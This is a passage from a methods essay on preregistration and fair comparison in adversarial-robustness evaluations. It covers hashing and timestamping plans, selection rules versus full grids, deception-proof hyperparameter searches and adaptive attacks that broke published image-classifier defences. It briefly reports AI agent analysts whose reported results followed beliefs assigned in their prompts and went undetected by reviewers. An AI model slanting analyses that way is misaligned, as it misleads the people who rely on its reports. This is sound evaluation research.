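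A hash does not record when a document was written. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how language models' personas drift during long coding sessions, comes with hashes of 15 planning documents. The researchers point out that the hashes establish only that the documents are intact, and that the evidence for timing is the dates in the documents' headers. Those dates don't prove when the documents were written, because anyone can type a date into a header.

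For the first three harness studies, the researchers recorded the freeze times in a private repository, and nobody independent timestamped them. The researchers attached the plans to the paper and gave hashes for the plans and the analysis scripts. Readers can therefore confirm that an attached plan matches its hash, but not that it existed before the runs. For the fourth study, the researchers registered the plan on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, which recorded it at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026.

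Version control falls in between. Git, the most common system, gives each saved version, or commit, a hash that also covers the commit before it, so changing an old plan changes every later hash. But the dates come from the researcher's own computer, and someone with a private repository can rebuild the whole history with new dates. The package study calls its commit times "self-attested" for this reason. Lu argues that a researcher can't revise a committed prediction without leaving evidence, but that is true only if somebody else has a copy of the original. Pushing the commit to a public host creates such a copy. In the language-model experiment with the automatic checks, the researchers pushed their frozen files to GitHub before the first call to the models under test, and GitHub's activity log records the push times.

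A timestamping service can date a plan without publishing it, because it receives only the plan's hash, which it signs together with the time. An August 2026 funding appeal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects, describes a tool called PRML that puts nine fields of an evaluation plan into a file, hashes it and obtains such a timestamp. The developer says the tool can't yet tie the plan to evidence from the run, so readers still have to rely on the team for when the run took place. The developer's claim that the timestamp proves "the bar was locked first" is therefore a little too strong.

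A hash may not keep a plan secret if the text is short, because anyone could hash "σ = 0.06", "σ = 0.12" and the other two options and see which one matches. The harness researchers had this problem when they uploaded the wrong files to an AI chat service. The files contained hashes of requests that included the correct answers, so someone could have recovered an answer by trying each option. The researchers therefore left seven questions out of every analysis.

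None of these records shows that the team hadn't seen any scores before registering. The invented team could run all 36 configurations in March, register the best one in April and run it again in May with the same seeds. It could also register a separate plan for each of the four noise scales and mention only the one that worked. A public registry makes the second trick riskier, because readers can search for the other plans. To limit the first, the team could agree to take its training seeds from a public lottery held after registration. That would prevent it from reusing a lucky network from March, but it could still register a configuration it already knew to be favourable.

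Restricting access to the outcomes helps more. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which compares decision models with market prices, used a single hash of the plan, configuration files and analysis code. A software lock on the 2026 prices checked that hash, and the researchers logged every read of the data. This is better evidence than a date alone, although they kept the log themselves and market prices are public. The invented team could ask a colleague outside the project to run the evaluation and hold back all scores until the fifth pair has finished.

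### Disclosure without a date

Many teams will not register anything, and they can still disclose what they tried. The Margin-Drop paper has an appendix that does this. Its main result is that a measurement taken during a 10-step attack predicts which of 42 image models will lose the most robustness under a 200-step attack, with a rank correlation of 0.811. The appendix lists the settings that the researchers varied during development:

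| Setting | Values tried | Value kept | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget, total change | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25 | Enough images survive the short attack |
| Perturbation budget, per colour value (in 255ths) | 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 0.375 | Same |
| Restarts | 1, 5, 10 | 5 for the main comparison | Same number for the short and long attacks |
| Steps | 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 | 200 for the long attack | 500 steps give almost the same ranking |

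The reasons are sensible, because a longer attack can make few additional images fail if nearly all of them fail under the short attack, and the models then can't differ much in how far they fall. The researchers also report the correlation under other choices. It was 0.717 when the short attack had one restart instead of five, and 0.819 when they limited the change to each colour value instead of the total change. These results let readers see that the conclusion doesn't depend on either choice.

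The appendix can't show whether the researchers already knew the correlation at ε = 0.25 when they chose that value. Readers also can't tell whether the list is complete. For example, it includes step sizes among the settings that varied, but gives only the pair that the researchers kept. This hardly matters for a result that holds under most settings. But the invented team's result might depend heavily on σ. In that case, a list of the noise scales the team tried would be a poor substitute for a dated plan, unless the team also published all the scores.

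### Guidance and uptake

General guidance for AI evaluations has started to include registration. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that covers an evaluation from its goals, through design and planning, to the final report. The team registers after completing the project plan and later documents any deviations. The protocol is meant especially for small and medium-sized teams, and the paper works through six example uses. Carro and colleagues warn that a reporting form filled in only after the evaluation can make questionable practices look respectable.

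Their plans are "not carved in stone", and a team can go back to an earlier stage at any point. That makes sense for a long project but needs care in a robustness comparison. If the invented team revises its goals after seeing the test scores, it has started a new study, which needs a new registration and preferably new images.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also announced an initial public draft of guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It deals with language models and AI agents, so it does not directly address attacks on image classifiers. According to the Manifund appeal, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to preregistration in science.

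There is little sign of such commitments in published documentation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered public information on 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing. The Manifund appeal reports a more striking figure from the same project: the field for preregistration was empty for all 635 benchmarks. (It gives the share as 0.0%, and a single completed field would have rounded to 0.2%.)

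The developer of PRML has an obvious stake in that number, which is easy to overinterpret. Reuel and colleagues fill in their cards largely from existing sources, and they leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. An empty field therefore means that their sources didn't mention a registration, and a team that registers its own test of a defence may never appear in a benchmark's documentation. Most of the registered studies described in this section also appeared after June 2026, when *Evaluation Cards* came out.

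The same caution applies to the developer's own count, which found that only three of 29 published case studies from a Singapore programme for testing AI systems let a reader work out the rule for passing. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, so some evaluators may be freezing their criteria without publishing them. That could be good practice inside the firm, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

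## Should one freeze a value, a selection rule or a whole grid?

The plan in the last section froze a single noise scale. The invented team could instead have frozen a rule for choosing the noise scale, or committed in advance to running all 36 configurations and summarising them in a stated way. All three options keep the team from choosing by the final scores, but they let it answer different questions and take very different amounts of work.

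For a comparison, suppose the defence has the following true effects, unknown to the team, on the large convolutional network at ε = 8/255.

| Noise scale σ | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain in robust accuracy (points) | +1 | +4 | +2 | −3 |

### One value

The team registers σ = 0.25, perhaps because Cohen and colleagues used it in their smoothing experiments. Because the team has no choice left to make, the measured gain averages the true 2 points. This option also takes the least compute. Under the last section's plan of five pairs, the team trains ten networks and attacks each one once.

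Readers learn little about other noise scales when a team freezes a single value. If the team had registered 0.50, it would have measured a loss of about 3 points, and readers might have dismissed a defence that works well at 0.12. A single value can also suit one architecture and not another. When Dashtbani and colleagues tuned a competing noise defence, the best σ for one classifier was almost nine times the best σ for another.

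### A rule applied to separate data

Alternatively, the team registers a rule before the pilot. It will train with each of the four noise scales, measure robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 on the 5,000 pilot images, and use the noise scale that scores highest. With the true gains above, the team would choose σ = 0.12 more than 99% of the time, ignoring variation between training runs. The gain in the final measurement on new images would then average almost 4 points.

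The team's claim now covers both the defence and its tuning procedure, which is probably closer to how an engineer would use the defence. The plan has to be longer because it must cover ties and the case where the best value is at the end of the list. If σ = 0.50 scored highest, for example, an even larger noise scale might do better.

A team that uses a selection rule must also decide how to choose the competitor's settings. The undefended network has no noise scale, but it has a learning rate, and in Zimmer and Karame's experiments changing the learning rate alone moved robust accuracy under one attack from 0% to 48%. Suppose each method has four candidate settings whose true robust accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2 points. If the team tunes its defence and leaves the undefended network at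 an average setting, the defence will appear about 2 points better even if the two methods are equally good when tuned. This advantage comes from a real difference between the settings, so it will persist on fresh images.

Equal tuning effort means giving each method the same number of trials on the same pilot images and judging them by the same criterion. In the example, the team also tries four learning rates for the undefended network. It trains eight networks in the pilot and ten for the final comparison.

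### A rule frozen before the later checks

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used a frozen selection rule in their study of image attacks, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* An ℓ1 budget limits the total amount by which an attacker may change an image's colour values, but the attacker can concentrate all of that change in a few values. The study tested how well such attacks still work when no single colour value may change by more than a cap. It covered six caps, from 2/255 to 64/255, as well as the attack with no cap. The rule was to select the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. They applied it separately to each combination of attack, model and budget, then kept the selected caps fixed through seven later checks.

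For 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained model, the selected caps ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, and the most common was 8/255. If Shirian and colleagues had frozen 8/255 for every combination, it would have missed the 95% mark in seven of them.

One of the later checks gave the attacks more computation. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the restarts from one to five raised the uncapped success rate of the APGD attack from 95.6% to 98.1%. At the selected cap of 16/255, the rate rose from 91.8% to 93.9%, which is still 95.8% of the uncapped rate. This check could have failed because the researchers had committed to keeping the cap fixed. After fixing the caps, they also tried other thresholds. Requiring 90% of the uncapped rate instead of 95% left the median cap at 8/255, while requiring 99% raised it to 32/255.

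Shirian and colleagues selected each cap on the same test images they used to report its success rate, which is the weak point. On one ImageNet classifier, APGD succeeded on 651 of 766 images at the selected cap, only three more than the rule required, so a slightly different set of images could have led to a looser cap. Chance matters less for the CIFAR results, which use more than 7,000 images each. Selecting the caps on separate images would have avoided the problem.

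The rule also depended on a reference that was sometimes poor. On a vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under a cap is also allowed without one, so the lower uncapped rate shows that the attack had searched badly. Because the rule used 63.5% as its reference, it selected a cap of 4/255, where the success rate was 67.25%. That is 106% of the reference but only 85% of the best rate found. The researchers kept the selection and reported the discrepancy, as a freeze requires, but the cap still warrants caution.

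### Two reasonable searches, two conclusions

A selection rule needs a list or range of values to search, and the choice of range can decide the result. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* by comparing three optimizers: plain SGD, Heavy Ball (SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next) and Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight).

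They first repeated a widely cited 2017 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They searched over a range of learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. SGD and Heavy Ball reached higher test accuracy than Adam, so a reader could reasonably conclude that non-adaptive optimizers work better.

Then they tuned one more of Adam's settings, a constant that is normally tiny. Adam divides each weight's step by the sum of this constant and a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. (The constant is usually written ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) With this constant in the search, all three optimizers performed about equally well, and the earlier conclusion no longer held.

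Cooper and colleagues expected this, because a very large constant outweighs the measure of the gradients, so every weight gets nearly the same step size and Adam behaves like Heavy Ball. A wide enough search was therefore bound to find a version of Adam that matched Heavy Ball. They note that a narrower claim, limited to Adam with a small constant, might have held.

A second example compared two kinds of momentum, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, on a small language model. Nesterov did better when the search covered nine learning rates (1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40), but Heavy Ball did better when it covered only four of these rates (10, 20, 30 and 40). Both searches look like ordinary practice.

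Repeating the runs does not solve the problem. In the image experiment, the researchers trained five networks for each setting, and the differences in the first search were clearly distinguishable from the variation between runs. A significance test accounts for the randomness within one search but not for the other searches a researcher might have chosen.

### The demon's test

Cooper and colleagues borrow Descartes' evil demon to define what a trustworthy comparison requires. The demon wants to mislead a reader about which method is better. It may run any search with any ranges and seeds, and throw away the records it dislikes. It can't falsify a run or control the random number generator, and its computing time is limited to t.

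They write B p for "the reader concludes p" and ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring this about within an average time of t". The demon must be certain to succeed in the end, but it may keep trying until it does. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every claim p,

¬( ◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p )

If someone with computing time t can lead the reader to conclude p, it must be impossible for anyone with the same time to lead the reader to conclude the opposite. The demon stands for the worst case, but an honest researcher who happens to pick an unlucky search range can cause the same error. Cooper and colleagues use logic instead of probability because there is no sensible way to say how likely a researcher is to choose one range over another.

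Freezing a single search does not meet this condition. If Wilson and colleagues had registered their search a year in advance, nobody could have accused them of choosing it by its scores, but another team could just as honestly have registered the search that included Adam's constant and reached the opposite conclusion. Similarly, with the noise defence, one team might freeze a plan that leaves the undefended network's learning rate at its usual value, while another freezes a plan that tunes it. If the two teams reach opposite conclusions, registration does not make either conclusion reliable.

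In principle, a cautious reader can always meet the condition by accepting p only if an ordinary reader would accept it and the demon could not have led that ordinary reader to ¬p in time t. The demon therefore can't lead the cautious reader to both p and ¬p. But people usually can't work out everything the demon could have done, so Cooper and colleagues also designed a practical procedure.

### Requiring repeated searches to agree

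The procedure uses random search, which samples each trial's settings at random from stated ranges. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it.

Suppose first that the ranges are fixed. A group can't support both p and ¬p, so at least one of these conclusions has a probability of at most one half of being supported by any given group. With ten groups of four trials, an honest researcher runs 40 trials. To force the less likely conclusion, the demon needs all ten groups to support it, which takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete searches on average, or about 41,000 trials.

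The demon may also be free to choose the ranges, within limits. Let e^γ be the largest factor by which the probability of any set of settings can differ between two permitted choices. Cooper and colleagues prove that the procedure is safe against a demon with time t if

R ≥ √( t · e^(γK) / K )

The time the honest researcher needs therefore grows only with the square root of the demon's time. The term e^(γK) is more worrying, because it reaches 16 for groups of four trials if the demon can double the probability of some settings. By the steps of the proof, ten groups then guarantee only that the demon needs about 73 trials, compared with 41,000 when the ranges are fixed. So the team should freeze the ranges as well as require agreement.

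Requiring a defence to win all ten groups also makes a good method harder to recognise. A useless defence with a 50% chance of winning each group would pass only once in 1,024 attempts on average, but a defence with a 90% chance would pass just 35% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues tested a more lenient version on the three optimizers. They ran 200 random trials for each, drew 11 of them at random, and recorded which conclusion the majority supported. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and accepted a conclusion only if a large enough share of the draws supported it. The table shows how the outcome depends on the required share.

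| Comparison | Draws finding Adam no worse | 75% required | 80% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 78.8% | Adam no worse | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Heavy Ball and Adam | 83.2% | Adam no worse | Adam no worse | No conclusion |

Reaching no conclusion at 90% seems right, since all three optimizers can reach an accuracy of about 92%. But the verdict depends on the required share, so a team using this method would have to freeze that too. The theorem covers unanimous groups, so it doesn't directly apply to this version.

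The experiment also shows that equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal tuning. Cooper and colleagues had already narrowed the range of Adam's constant by searching for the values at which Adam did best, and none of Adam's 200 trials failed. About three in ten of Heavy Ball's trials collapsed to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, mostly where the learning rate or momentum was high, and these failures counted against Heavy Ball in the vote. Cooper and colleagues reasonably take the spread as grounds not to rely on a single run, but a narrower range for Heavy Ball could well have changed the 83.2%.

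They recommend explaining how the search ranges were chosen and making each range wide enough to include values where performance starts to fall. The invented team's four noise scales are wide enough because they extend past σ = 0.12, where the true gain peaks at 4 points before declining.

### The whole grid

Freezing the whole grid commits the team to a multiverse analysis, like the one that gave Nießl and colleagues 288 rankings. The method is often better at exposing a fragile result than at settling a question. In 2014, for example, a study reported that hurricanes with female names were deadlier than those with male names. Other researchers later fitted thousands of plausible models to the same data and found the original estimate was an extreme outlier.

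For the invented team, the grid consists of its 36 configurations. For each training seed, it needs twelve defended networks (four noise scales for each of three architectures) and three undefended ones, and it attacks each of them at all three perturbation budgets. With five seeds, the costs compare as follows:

| What the team freezes | Networks to train | Runs of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One value, σ = 0.25 | 10 | 10 |
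| A rule, with equal tuning for both methods | 18 | 18 |
| All 36 configurations | 75 | 225 |

Freezing the whole grid protects readers from an unrepresentative configuration, which freezing one value can't do. But 36 results don't give a single conclusion, so the team also has to name a summary in advance. Otherwise it could look at the average, the worst result and the number of wins, and then emphasise whichever is most flattering.

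An average is the simplest choice. In an earlier example, the defence gained 4 points for the small network at ε = 2/255 and lost 1 point in the other 32 configurations. The average is a loss of 0.4 points, which is accurate but does not show the one situation where the defence helps. The average is also less precise than it would be if the 36 comparisons were independent, because they share the same images. With one seed and a correlation of 0.5 between results, its standard error is 1.13 points, compared with 1.58 for a single comparison.

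The worst result makes sense for a safety claim, but it is biased downwards. If the defence truly gains 3 points everywhere, the lowest of 36 independent results will average about −0.35 points with one seed, so the defence will seem slightly harmful. A plan that uses the worst case has to allow for this, for example by setting a threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons.

The team could also show the results as a curve over perturbation budgets, which leaves more of the judgement to readers, who may care about different budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* does this for 30 published defences. For each image, the attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε, so a single set of runs covers every budget.

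The curves show how much a ranking can depend on ε. When the researchers recalculated the AutoAttack ranking over a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places under a limit on the total size of the change (the ℓ2 norm). All ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places under a limit on each colour value (the ℓ∞ norm). Under the ℓ∞ limit, however, the researchers found only one pair of classifiers whose curves crossed above the standard budget, so most of the reordering there probably happens at smaller budgets.

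*Adversarial Frontiers* ranks defences without choosing an ε by reducing each curve to a single score. The area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. The score is this area divided by the area under a "defense frontier", which combines the best result for each image from any defence in the pool. Because all the scores share this divisor, adding a strong defence to the pool lowers the other scores without changing their order, whereas adding a new attack can change the order.

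An average like this still weights budgets in a way that may not suit the reader. Suppose every image needs a change of 6/255 to fool classifier A, while for classifier B half the images need 2/255 and half need 12/255. B has the higher average, 7/255, but at ε = 4/255 A gets every image right and B gets only half. Rankings can also change with the kind of limit. The classifier that came first of 20 on CIFAR-10 under the limit on each colour value came 16th under the limit on total size. Researchers who use the index don't have to choose ε, but they still have to choose the kind of change, the attacks and the images.

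Curves can also save computation, because more attack effort can only lower a classifier's curve. If a new defence's curve after a short attack is already below an established defence's curve after a long one, the researcher can reject the new defence without attacking it further. *Adversarial Frontiers* gives an example in which 4,000 passes through the network, a third of the full effort, were enough.

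The team can treat different kinds of settings differently. The perturbation budget ε describes the attacker, and different readers face different attackers, so it makes sense to report results at all three values. The noise scale σ is part of the defence, and its users would tune it, so a selection rule is more suitable. The team could use the rule to choose σ for each architecture and then report nine comparisons, three architectures at three budgets each. For settings that describe neither the attacker nor the defence, such as the number of images, one frozen value is enough.

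### Using AI analysts to map the alternatives

A grid contains only the options that someone thought of. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used AI agents to find more options, and showed how easily an analyst's expectations can shape a result. They chose four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, they gave every agent the same data and a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs. They also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and no prompt asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, so the study produced 160 reports.

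The reported results followed the assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship. The two groups had nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents tried more models, and the gap widened again when the agents chose which result to report.

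Fixing one choice in advance did not solve the problem. In a further experiment on the immigration data, Miao and colleagues specified the measures of both immigration and welfare support, so that every agent estimated the same quantity. The gap between the groups remained similar. The agents could still choose the statistical model, countries, years and control variables. Likewise, if the invented team freezes σ but not the attack or the training recipe, it keeps most of its freedom.

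Reviewers did not catch the slant. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of three human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 reports they examined. The human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis was sound. But the pass rates for the two opposing beliefs did not differ significantly, and the final reports alone would have given a reader little basis for detecting the slant.

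Miao and colleagues propose measuring where a reported result lies among the analyses that someone could have run. Let t₀ be the reported result, T(A) the result of analysis A on the same data, and Π a stated distribution of reasonable analyses. The m-value is

m = 2 · min{ Pr(T(A) ≤ t₀), Pr(T(A) ≥ t₀) }

with A drawn from Π. A p-value describes how unusual a result would be with other data and the same analysis. An m-value describes how unusual it is with the same data and other analyses. If researchers reported a typical analysis each time, 5% of m-values would be below 0.05.

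For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 collecting 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review, from agents with opposing beliefs and agents with none. They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams, and 13.5% were below 0.05. This fits with selective reporting, but it could also reflect a difference between human and AI methods, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model the agents had not used.

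An m-value needs a large set of analyses. With only 36, even the most extreme choice cannot have an m-value below 0.05. If the invented team reports its best result, only one result in the grid is at least that high, so the m-value is 2 × 1/36 = 0.056.

A low m-value also does not prove an error. If the defence helps only small networks at small budgets, those results are real, though unusual. For attacks, an outlier may be what a researcher wants. If 35 weak attacks leave a classifier at 60% robust accuracy and one strong attack reduces it to 10%, the strong attack gives the best estimate of the worst case. Miao and colleagues suggest that their method could apply to AI evaluations, where conclusions change with the choice of benchmark, but they have not tested it there. In a robustness benchmark, the method would be more useful for checking a choice of σ or architecture than a choice of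 attack.

### Who chooses the grid?

A team can also choose a grid after seeing scores. Suppose the team from the last example leaves out the vision transformer and the largest perturbation budget. The average over the remaining 16 configurations is +0.25 points, up from −0.4. If the team also leaves out the large convolutional network, the average over the remaining eight is +1.5. Either smaller grid would look reasonable in a paper, and the team could truthfully write that it had reported every configuration in the grid.

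The spacing of the values matters too. Adding σ = 0.10, 0.14 and 0.16 to the noise scales would give much more weight to values near 0.12, where the defence works best, even though the grid would look more thorough. An m-value similarly depends on how often each kind of analysis appears in the comparison set. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set with a different AI model and agent program, the m-value stayed on the same side of 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. That is reassuring for this question, though both sets came from AI agents working under similar instructions.

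The team should therefore register its grid, the weights and the summary before it sees any evaluation scores, and give a reason for each boundary. The most convincing reasons come from outside the project, such as perturbation budgets that a public leaderboard already uses or noise scales from earlier papers. The team could also ask a researcher who doubts the defence to add configurations before the freeze. The experiment with AI agents supports this, because agents with opposing beliefs explored different kinds of analysis, and a grid drawn up by one side alone would have given less weight to the other side's choices.

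## Should the attack be frozen when a real attacker would adapt?

The invented team's plan fixes every detail of its PGD attack, including the step size. A real attacker would study the noise defence and keep changing the attack until it worked. If the frozen attack copes badly with noise, the defence will look stronger than it is, and rerunning the attack with new seeds will repeat the mistake. But if the team may change the attack, it can also stop improving the attack as soon as the result looks good.

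### How tailored attacks broke published defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient missing, wrong or random, so attacks that follow the gradient failed even though small changes that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model specified in each defence's paper.

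The techniques were fairly simple. If one step of a defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the defence normally but calculate the gradient as if that step were a similar, smooth function. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. One defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Its accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) when the attack took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. The inventors of another defence, which randomly resized images, had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible". Their own best attack left an accuracy of 32.8%, and averaging reduced it to zero.

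Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned such failures into general advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers developed and tuned them against earlier defences. Evaluators should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take whatever time is needed but must stay within the limits stated for the defence. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes of total size up to 1.5, fooling it with a larger change does not refute that claim.

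*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly all new defences by 2020 included some test against an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. They reported every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards. But they chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general.

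One of the 13 was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels from an image, then reconstructs and classifies it. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the inventors' attack, using 200 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. They then averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions.

| Network | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, also trained on attacked images | 50% | 32% |

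The same architecture, trained on attacked images without ME-Net, has a robust accuracy of just over 40%. ME-Net therefore seems to help under the original attack but lowers robust accuracy under the tailored one. A team that had preregistered the original attack could have followed its plan perfectly and still wrongly concluded that ME-Net helps.

Defenders can also tailor a defence to a fixed attack. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues planned a contest that would begin with three fixed attacks. They expected this warm-up to attract many "uninteresting defenses" that worked only against those three.

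### Why a fixed attack is still useful

The quality of an adaptive evaluation depends on the skill of the person who carries it out. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give the same kind of test whoever runs it.

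AutoAttack adjusts to each classifier, but by a rule fixed in advance. One of its four attacks looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and another, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. The other two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the classifier's error or if the search has stalled. Croce and Hein therefore froze a selection rule for the step size, in the sense of the last section, rather than a single value.

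Croce and Hein tested 49 published classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. For the other classifier, the original paper used an attack with 180 restarts and reported an accuracy only 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

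A plan that freezes a standard attack also has to freeze the code, since different software can run the same attack differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks. Every attack gets the same compute budget, counted in passes through the network, and is scored on how close it comes to the best results of all the attacks combined. APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when run from one software library and 26% from another.

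The RobustBench leaderboard excludes classifiers that have random components, have gradients that are generally zero, or run an optimisation procedure for each prediction. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack has proved reliable against such defences. These exclusions make the leaderboard more trustworthy, but they leave out many of the defences that most need an adaptive attack, including the invented team's defence.

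AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for classifiers that meet these conditions. The inventors of one defence had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added an automatic warning for any classifier on which Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack is a random search and should rarely find much that those attacks missed, so a drop of this size suggests that the gradients are misleading. The warning is in effect a rule, fixed in advance, for when to adapt the attack.

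The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Athalye and colleagues listed five common signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that it can't be conclusive because the five signs don't cover every case. They focus on defences that add noise to the network, so the invented team should not rely on the list either.

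RobustBench shows adaptive results from outside researchers in a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. This column can change the order of the leaderboard, as it did for MeanSparse, an operation that developers add to a network after training. In April 2026, the same network with and without MeanSparse held the top two places on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 leaderboard had a similar pair.

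| Images | Network | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | With MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | With MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. Both gains disappeared when the tailored attack replaced the gradient of the added operation with a smooth approximation. The best known figures even suggest small losses, but these are less certain because the original networks may not have been attacked as thoroughly.

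The dispute was still open in 2026. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists the reliability of fixed attack suites among five contradictions in the research literature. It describes a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also describes how defences that clean images with a generative model collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, much as happened in 2018. But the two studies that the review sets against fixed suites are mainly about robustness to several kinds of attack, so part of the contradiction comes from a difference in threat model. For language models, the review mentions a redesigned attack that raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

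In practice, the two camps are fairly close. Croce and colleagues publish adaptive results alongside AutoAttack's. Tramèr and colleagues want evaluations to focus on adaptive attacks, but also recommend including a standard attack to show that simple methods fail. They note that AutoAttack had only partial success against two defences that they broke completely.

### When the strongest attack should count

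Although earlier sections warned against reporting the best of many results, reporting the strongest of many attacks can be legitimate because anyone can verify a successful attack on a deterministic classifier. If an altered image stays within the perturbation budget and the classifier mislabels it, the classifier is not robust on that image, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

Let n be the number of test images and Bᵢ the set of images that the classifier gets wrong under attack i. After k attacks, the true robust accuracy on these images is at most

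1 − |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ| / n

where the bars count the images that at least one attack broke. Another attack can add images to this set but can't remove any, so the upper bound can only fall or stay the same. It can never fall below the true value for these images.

Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each leave a robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images but break 500 distinct images between them, the combined robust accuracy is 50%. In Croce and Hein's tests, one classifier had a clean accuracy of 79.28%. The attack that looks for the smallest change failed on every image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44% and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

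The bound applies only to the classifier. If researchers tune a new attack on the test images and then claim that it beats an older, untuned attack, their comparison suffers from post-hoc selection. Generalising from 1,000 images to others also still involves sampling error.

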